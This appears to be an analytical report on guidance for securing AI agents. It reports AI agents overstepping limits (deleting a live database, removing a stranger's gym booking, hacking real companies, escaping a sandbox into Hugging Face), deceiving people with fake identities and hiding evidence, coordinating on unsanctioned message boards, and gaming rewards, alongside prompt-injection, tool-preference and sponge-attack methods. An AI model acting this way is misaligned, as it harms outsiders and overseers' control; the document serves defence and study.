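Ma and colleagues replaced the fixed text with an LLM that writes an injection, is given its success rate and tries again, for only six rounds. The LLM has no access to the target model's internals and isn't told which defence is in place. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by the filter PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0 to 28 per cent. With another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless text that agents needed, which reduced the agents' completion rate on ordinary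 tasks by a quarter to a half.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so any filter tested on Haiku would have looked excellent, whatever its quality.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test in November 2026. They added attacks to three existing benchmarks of agents' usefulness. An LLM with access to a description of the defence refined each attack over as many as 12 rounds. Each attack cost less than 40 US cents to produce. The table gives the results on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, except with Meta-SecAlign, which uses a different model, so its results are not directly comparable.

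| Defence | Method | Successful attacks | Task score without an attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1× |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request around outside text | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2.1% | 22.9% | – |
| DataSentinel | Detects injections | 41.7% | 77.1% | 1.04× |
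| MELON | Detects injections | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67× |
| PromptArmor | Detects injections | 35.4% | 78.0% | 1.19× |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| CaMeL | Separates instructions from data | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

The AppWorld set has only 51 attacks, so the gap between sandwiching and spotlighting is about two attacks. An attack also counted as successful if the model requested the harmful action, whether or not the action took place. Still, the detectors did poorly by a wide margin. Stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, resisted better than DeepSeek's, but more than 20 per cent of attacks on each still succeeded.

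### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes a different approach from the filters. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in Friday's email from the electricity company. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and pay the bill. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies fixed rules before each action.

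If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding mail. The attacker could still supply a false account number. Preventing this requires a rule, such as allowing payments only to known accounts, and Ma and colleagues note that the protection depends on the rules being correct.

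Of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL protected best overall but reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. In Wang and colleagues' test, the agent scored about three-fifths lower on AppWorld with CaMeL than with no defence. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. Wang and colleagues add that limits on how their software delivered the planted text affected CaMeL's results, so the lack of successful attacks may be partly because some never reached it.

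Some of the lost work is probably due to CaMeL's design. The program has to be written before anything reads the outside text, and nobody can write a program to carry out the tasks on a to-do list without reading the list. Much command-line work is similar, since the result of one command determines the next. The guidance doesn't mention CaMeL, but its advice to define "explicit control flows to bound autonomous planning" is similar, and it doesn't warn that this can prevent an agent from completing some tasks.

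Less strict designs may balance security and usefulness better. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, trace back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in at most 11 per cent of cases for any type of task, and the agents completed at most 7 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues tested neither, but DRIFT, which they did test, let through 22.9 per cent of attacks on AppWorld and no more than 9 per cent in the main AgentDojo results, so Progent and ROPE might also do worse in a more demanding setting. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), confidence in defences of this type is premature because most of the evidence for them still comes from fixed attacks.

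### Two hundred attempts

Even a good filter may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^200). The chance is about even after 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 200 attempts down to 1 per cent, the filter would have to stop about 99.995 per cent of them.

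An instruction that passes the filter may still fail to influence the model. If only one in ten of the instructions that passed influenced the model, the probability of at least one success would fall to about 18 per cent. But this figure assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, and an instruction disguised as routine business text may well get past both.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Anthropic's results for two of its older models show how far off the simple calculation can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a graphical interface, without extra safeguards.

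| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and always fail in others. A filter can be uneven in the same way. It might stop every message of 99 kinds and miss every message of the hundredth. If all kinds were equally common, it would stop 99 per cent of messages on average. An attacker who sent the same blocked message 200 times would fail every time, but one who found the hundredth kind would get through every time and could use it against every other company with that filter. Attackers also learn from their failures, as the rise from 0 to 28 per cent against PIGuard shows. The 87 per cent therefore illustrates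 how small risks add up, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but extra safeguards on the graphical agent only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. Its successor Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios, and that the success rate in a Gray Swan test was 2 per cent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

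These are impressive results, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't prove the true success rate is zero. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce zero successes about one time in twenty. The scenarios also cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A company could protect the email agent by improving its filter or by removing the agent's ability to download files. If the filter stops 99.9 per cent of injection attempts instead of 99, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts gets through falls from 87 to 18 per cent. If the company keeps the old filter but removes the ability to download files, an attacker may still mislead the agent, which might then mislabel a message or miss a warning, but the agent can't download malware no matter how many emails arrive or how cleverly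 the attacker words them.

Better detection makes successful attacks less frequent, but how much it helps depends on how closely the next attack resembles those in the tests. A limit on permissions still applies when an attack uses new wording. For this reason David C recommends concentrating on safeguards that don't rely on an LLM, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes injection in agents with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The agencies recommend both filters and permission limits without ranking them, but the test results support starting with the limits.

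Removing tools doesn't help when the attack uses an action that the agent must be able to perform. On AppWorld, attacks that altered something the agent was already going to do, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than those that added a new action. The operator of a payments agent therefore needs to check each payment against detailed rules, using records that the attacker can't edit, or have a person approve it. Detection is still useful as a warning, since an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed ones may show up in the logs. David C thinks that if the remaining risk is more than the organisation can tolerate, the job may not be a good use for an LLM.

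## Agents that act in ways nobody intended

An agent can also cause harm while carrying out an honest request, without anyone attacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss this under behaviour risks. They draw on concerns from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Cybersecurity agencies usually write about intruders and faulty software, but the six behind this guidance warn of "strategic deception" by AI systems, though they cite no studies.

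The agencies' clearest example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets a goal as written but defeats its purpose. Suppose the updates require one ten-minute reboot a month. Over 30 days, a server that installs them is available 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a server that skips them. An agent judged only on that figure does better by leaving known security flaws unpatched. The agencies also warn of over-optimisation, in which an agent takes extreme or unsafe steps because nothing enforces limits on its actions.

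An agent may also misread an ambiguous request, which is a different problem. "Clean up the logs" could mean archiving them or deleting them, and clearer wording would fix this. The uptime goal is already clear but incomplete, so its owner has to add the missing conditions, such as a rule that an unpatched server scores zero.

The agencies first refer cautiously to actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which avoids any claim about what an agent intends. In the next paragraph they are less cautious and refer to systems hiding their "true capabilities and intentions". Their examples are an agent that misreports its actions to avoid being shut down and one that conceals security flaws it has found. They add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may develop abilities that nobody programmed or foresaw.

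### A deleted database

Six days before the NSA announced the guidance, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In about nine seconds the company lost its live data, including three months of reservations, and the backups attached to the volume.

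Crane blamed the hosting company, Railway, because its programming interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports part of each claim. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and the token gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens but, Abdelwahab concedes, didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the programming interface deleted data immediately. Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups and has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

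Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That fits the facts, but a model can generate a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't describe what led to the action, so Railway's record of the request is better evidence. The case looks more like a wrong assumption combined with too much access than like specification gaming.

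### A place in a gym class

The Australian case is closer to the agencies' definition. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he mentioned a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cybersecurity organisation, adds that the assistant ran a Claude model through OpenClaw and later said it couldn't restore the stranger's place.

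Axios reports that the man told the agent to move him up the list, while AUSCERT reports that he asked whether it could improve his position. If he only asked a question, the agent took an action he hadn't requested. AUSCERT also reports that the agent described the removal as part of testing its capabilities.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a reminder on 11 August, a day after ABC News in Australia reported the case. It noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, linked the case to specification gaming and referred readers to the guidance. The term fits because the agent got a better position by breaking rules that the man had presumably taken for granted. The reminder also told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class looks like such a task, but the risk came from the method the agent chose, which the man couldn't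 have predicted from the task.

### Break-ins during security tests

Developers and governments test how well models can hack, often with a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking because they want to measure the most a model can do. The agents in the following cases were therefore told to attack something, but nobody intended them to attack people and companies outside the exercise.

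The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case was one agent's attempt to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

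AISI itself cautions that it had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to avoid approaching real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since an agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not establish how far the agents treated the targets as fictional in their reasoning. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 4 August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

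Anthropic found four incidents in its own records, all in exercises that the same outside company had built. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.
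- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after its reasoning text identified the target as real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In their reasoning text, the models had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic took this as a sign of honest error. In its September assessment, the company concluded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from their own statements. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning that explained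 away evidence that the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task.

Experiments support the later view. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw, then restarted it from points in the original record. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

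In July, Anthropic had also found it encouraging that the research model stopped by itself. When researchers reran the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but this revision has some credibility because it makes them look worse. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

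OpenAI had prompted Anthropic's search by disclosing on 21 July that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of that review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. Fortune also describes OpenAI agents using a German wiki as a message board, which the company apparently chose not to disclose.

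In another OpenAI case, an agent was looking up statistics about Australia during an internal evaluation in June. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), it got around blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics and reached files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The company discovered the activity in August and notified Australian officials on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took "way too long", while OpenAI said it had needed the time to establish the facts. Many ordinary organisations might ask an agent to look up statistics, so this case is more relevant to them than the hacking exercises are.

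### Deception and awareness of tests

Earlier evidence of deception came mainly from experiments. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) treated the two organisations' work as a warning of plausible future harm, not as an incident. AISI's case went further because the agent deceived real people without being told to. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task.

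This supports only part of the agencies' claim. The agent misled outsiders to finish its job, whereas the agencies' example is an agent that misleads its operators to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in its four incidents.

The agencies expect agents to change their behaviour to do well in tests. Anthropic's work provides some evidence of this. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

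But the company's simulations of the incidents mostly suggest the opposite. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as at least partly fake in their reasoning text. Mythos 5 did the same when dealing with real companies, and its actions had real consequences.

A model that recognises a test may therefore behave well because it is being watched, and then behave worse in use. It may also behave badly because it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic could not tell how much of its newer models' bad behaviour in simulations happened for this second reason.

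The incidents mostly involved agents using familiar skills in unexpected ways, rather than showing unexpected abilities. The testers knew that the models could hack, but AISI had never seen an agent use internet access, which it had for downloading tools, to manipulate real people.

Mythos 5's attempt to publish its package is a good example of the long chains of actions that the agencies warn about. The agent needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to find money for the number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. Each step was simple, but a tester who had checked the agent's skills one by one could easily have missed what it could do by combining them.

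### Training and testing

The agencies recommend starting in training, with adversarial testing and reward modelling. In adversarial testing, developers create situations where a shortcut would help the agent reach its goal. In reward modelling, a model learns to score the agent's behaviour. The score should cover security as well as performance. For the uptime agent, developers could simulate a server with an update waiting, check whether the agent skips it, and use the failures as training examples.

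A simulated environment lets the agent make such mistakes safely, but a badly built one can train it to behave badly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight other Claude models never did. Anthropic also suspects that models trained largely in simulations may tend to treat a situation as simulated whenever the evidence is unclear. The guidance recommends simulated training without mentioning either problem.

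Training can also teach an agent when to stop. Anthropic built tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, which it now calls a mistake. It did so partly because it feared the tasks made the model lazy, and employees also found the version trained without them much more usable.

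The agencies recommend testing an agent at several levels of autonomy and in varied conditions. A developer might first give it read-only tools, then permission to make changes, then web access, and repeat the tests with other agents present. AISI's experience shows why each new model needs these tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

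The agencies also suggest Best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses to the same prompt and selects the best. This helps show the most an agent can do, but a safety tester needs to examine the worst responses too. Detecting rare failures requires many runs. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in one of 35 runs, and at that rate a tester who ran the challenge ten times would have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

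The agencies' list omits two important conditions, long tasks and tasks with no permitted solution. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found a model retained instructions less reliably in long runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In three of those four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its intended target before it attacked a real one.

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, depends on someone thinking of the right scenario. Anthropic audits its models this way before release, but the audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the limits set. Once the testers knew what to look for, the problem was easy to find. In an exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82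 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The software running the test was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use.

Near the end of the guidance, the agencies admit that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their advice on testing is still useful because a failed test is good evidence that an agent is unsafe, although a pass is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

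The last remedy is rollback, which means keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can restore known-good behaviour. Rollback can be effective before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after the model began addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and gaming a reward for honesty.

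After release, it is harder to say which version is good. In Anthropic's simulations, the older Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21 per cent of the capture-the-flag runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. But in another test, it tried to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, in 56 per cent of runs, almost as often as Mythos 5 (59 per cent). Restoring an old version of an agent also does not undo what the new one did, such as making someone lose a place at the gym.

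### Which controls would have worked

Limits on access would probably have helped more than better testing in most of the incidents. Rules requiring human approval would also have helped in some cases, if software had enforced them.

| Incident | Could testing have revealed the problem? | Controls that would probably have prevented or contained it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only if a test combined a login error with a powerful token left within reach | A token restricted to staging would have prevented it, and delayed deletion would have made it easy to undo |
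| Gym booking | It might have shown a tendency to exploit flaws, but not this particular flaw | The gym's system should have refused to let one customer cancel another's place; approval by the user could also have stopped it |
| AISI | This was a test, and it did reveal the problem | Restricting internet access to the necessary downloads would have prevented most of it |
| Anthropic | Yes, with an impossible task and mixed signs of reality | A sealed network would have prevented the intrusions |
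| Hugging Face | Possibly, if testers had first asked the models to try to escape | Isolation failed, so containment depended on further barriers |
| Medicare portal | Possibly, with a simulated site that blocked requests | Uncertain, because the agent had a legitimate reason to visit the site |

The PocketOS agent used a token it found on the machine, so the company needed to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach as well as restrict its account. In the gym case, least privilege on the user's side would have achieved little, because the assistant apparently needed only an ordinary customer's access. The gym's software accepted a request it should have refused.

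Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The new wording is easy to adopt but, unlike isolation, works only if the model obeys. The Hugging Face case shows that a capable model may still find a way through isolation.

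## Groups of agents, tools and outside components

A system can fail even when each of its parts works roughly as intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this structural risk because it arises from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. One agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, and a tool's publisher can influence everything connected to the tool.

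### From a small flaw to a data leak

In the agencies' scenario, a planning agent divides the work, a retrieval agent looks up information and an execution agent acts on it. They delegate tasks to one another and choose their own tools, with little validation. A small flaw in the orchestration logic that coordinates them makes them replan repeatedly and pass on vague subtasks.

The agencies don't describe the flaw, but it could be as ordinary as two rules that are reasonable separately but cause trouble together. Suppose the retrieval agent labels an answer "partial" whenever a record is missing, and the planning agent splits a task in two whenever the answer is partial. If every new task also comes back partial, one task becomes 1,024 after ten rounds.

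The extra tool calls and messages strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then invent results (hallucinations), which downstream agents accept as true. In these conditions, an agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool's reply contains harmful instructions (a form of prompt injection) that compromise another agent. Because the agents trust one another's messages, false information spreads and the attacker reaches sensitive documents that the company stores for retrieval.

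The agencies write that these failures emerge "not from a single bug" but from the system's structure. That is too strong, since the scenario starts with a bug and the leak also requires a bad tool, but a weaker version holds. Fixing the bug would leave the system open to the next one, whereas a limit on replanning, a rule that a failed lookup must return an error, or a list of approved tools would each stop the chain of failures at a different point.

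### Overload attacks

An attacker can cause the same kind of overload deliberately with a sponge attack, which makes a system use excessive computing power, memory or calls to other services. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this through the material an agent reads. The attacker can plant text that stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again at every later step. A tool can also return an enormous result, or false errors that make the agent keep retrying and replanning.

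Planted text raises the cost of every later model call because the model processes it again each time. If a tool adds 10,000 unnecessary tokens and the agent then calls the model 50 more times, the model processes 500,000 extra tokens. Chen and colleagues cite a study that reported costs per query up to 658 times higher than normal. The agent may still finish the job, so its owner may not notice the extra cost until the bill arrives.

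The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. A limit on each attempt does little if the agent can start another, so Chen and colleagues keep the budget in software that the agent can't change. Each subtask gets one allowance of tokens, which retrying doesn't renew, and any recovery draws on a fixed shared reserve. The list of subtasks is also fixed before work begins, so the planning agent in the example above couldn't create 1,024 of them with an allowance each. The design prevents an unlimited bill, but an attacker can still stop the job by using up the allowance, which may be worse than the bill for a hospital or a power company.

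### How agents choose the wrong tool

"Squatting" means publishing a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one. Suppose a company uses a tool called "invoice-reader" and its system looks up tools by name in a public directory. An attacker can publish "invoice_reader" there and wait for a request to reach it by mistake. The agencies also warn that some tools and agents load new packages while they run, so unreviewed code can enter a system the company has already checked.

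The attacker may not need a similar name, because models choose tools largely by their written descriptions. The agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured this by offering models pairs of tools that differed only in their descriptions. To one description they added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3 per cent of cases and the other in 10.5 per cent. Combining several such edits raised the ratio to more than 11 to 1.

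The agencies recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language. This would remove the crudest advertising, but GPT-4.1 was also much more likely to use a tool that was described as actively maintained by its developers, which a reviewer might well consider factual. When two tools had identical descriptions, the model used the one listed first in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may choose better. A company can avoid the problem by approving only one tool for each job.

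### False messages and misleading agents

Agents that work together send each other messages, often over weakly protected connections. An eavesdropper can learn what the system does and collect sensitive data. An attacker who can also write to the connection can alter messages, forge new ones or replay old ones. Signatures alone don't prevent replay. If an agent sends a signed instruction to pay £5,000, the attacker can copy it and resend it the next day, and the signature will still be valid. The agencies therefore ask for "freshness checks" as well as integrity checks. In practice, each message carries an expiry time or a number that the recipient accepts only once.

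These measures don't help when a genuine agent sends false information. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested this with groups of five agents, all running the same model. Each agent knew part of a story in which several characters move an object, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. A majority found the right answer in 72.5 per cent of runs when all five agents were honest, but in only 14.2 per cent when one lied. Of the three models tested, Grok 4.5 did best in honest groups and worst in those with a liar.

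The liar was always an agent that knew the object's final location, so the group also lost important evidence, which probably explains part of the fall. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning. But the agents adopted the false account more readily than the matching true one, and honest agents kept passing it on after the liar had left the discussion. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on a wrong answer, but no more likely to find the right one.

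An operator who discovers a compromised agent therefore has to do more than switch it off, because its claims may survive in other agents' messages and in any memory they share. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes it much harder to restore a system to a clean state. Repetition makes this worse, because agents may treat agreement among themselves as evidence that a claim is correct (*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2026). If three agents repeat a claim that a fourth invented, a fifth may count four sources where there is only one. The agencies recommend that agents show where key parts of a response came from, which would help the fifth agent notice that the claim has a single source, provided the references lead back to it.

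### How errors build up

Small mistakes add up even without an attacker. If each step of a job is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is about 90 per cent for 5 steps and 67 per cent for 20.

If a checker after each step catches 90 per cent of errors, and the system corrects every error caught, the error rate per step falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent and a 20-step job succeeds 96 per cent of the time. But a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will always miss some kinds of error. If half of the agent's errors are of these kinds and the checker catches 90 per cent of the rest, the error rate per step falls only to 1.1 per cent, which is half the reduction.

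| Steps | No checker | Checker with independent errors | Checker that shares half the agent's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 58% |

A checker helps less the more its blind spots overlap with the agent's, and if it shares all of them, the figures in the "No checker" column still apply. If the agent's own errors tend to occur together, for example because it has misread the whole request, more runs will be free of errors than the table shows, but the bad runs will contain more of them.

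Real chains also differ from this calculation because later agents sometimes correct earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains in which each agent saw the original question and all previous answers before writing its own. Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions removed unsupported claims but lost some correct information. Hallucinations can spread downstream, as the agencies warn, but passing work along a chain doesn't always make it worse.

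How agents are arranged in a group makes a difference. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations. It reports that groups without any cross-checking amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a central coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computing work caused by poor coordination, not of the number of wrong results. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

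The type of task mattered more. A centrally coordinated group scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at once. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Separating agents by function, as the agencies advise, can improve security but may also produce more failures on sequential work.

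### Whether agents can check one another

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They suggest using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs. They don't advise running those agents on different models, so a company could follow the advice by using several instances of the same model.

Taking a majority vote among repeated samples from one model would achieve very little. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions were correct. They estimated how strongly the judgements behind each pair of votes were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated samples from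 one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single vote.

Pairs of open models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. If the members of a committee erred independently, a majority vote would become almost perfect as the committee grew, provided each member was right more often than not. Correlation limits this improvement. By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one model.

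Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit when nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli calculated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

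People disagree on some of these items, so the "correct" answer, the majority view of 100 people, was sometimes debatable. Even so, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one set of sentences and clearly better on two others. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) was more useful. Its 21 judges included several versions of the same models and were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed each individual judge. A panel can therefore be worth having, but a company shouldn't treat 21 approvals as 21 separate pieces of evidence.

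For two checkers, the important figure is how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express it as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10 and 5 per cent, independent checkers both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. If the better checker's errors are all ones that the other also makes, the figure is 5 per cent, ten times higher. With a correlation of 0.25, the average they measured between models' text answers, it is about 2.1 per cent.

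The formula also shows why mixing model families may not help if the different checker makes more mistakes. In one test, which read the models' internal states, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading those states, shared false acceptances rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so a company that picks the best model from each developer may get less variety than it expects.

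Copies of one model can still be useful against some attacks. If an attacker has planted instructions in text that one agent reads, a second copy that hasn't read that text may refuse to approve the action they call for. This fails if the first agent includes the malicious text in its request for approval.

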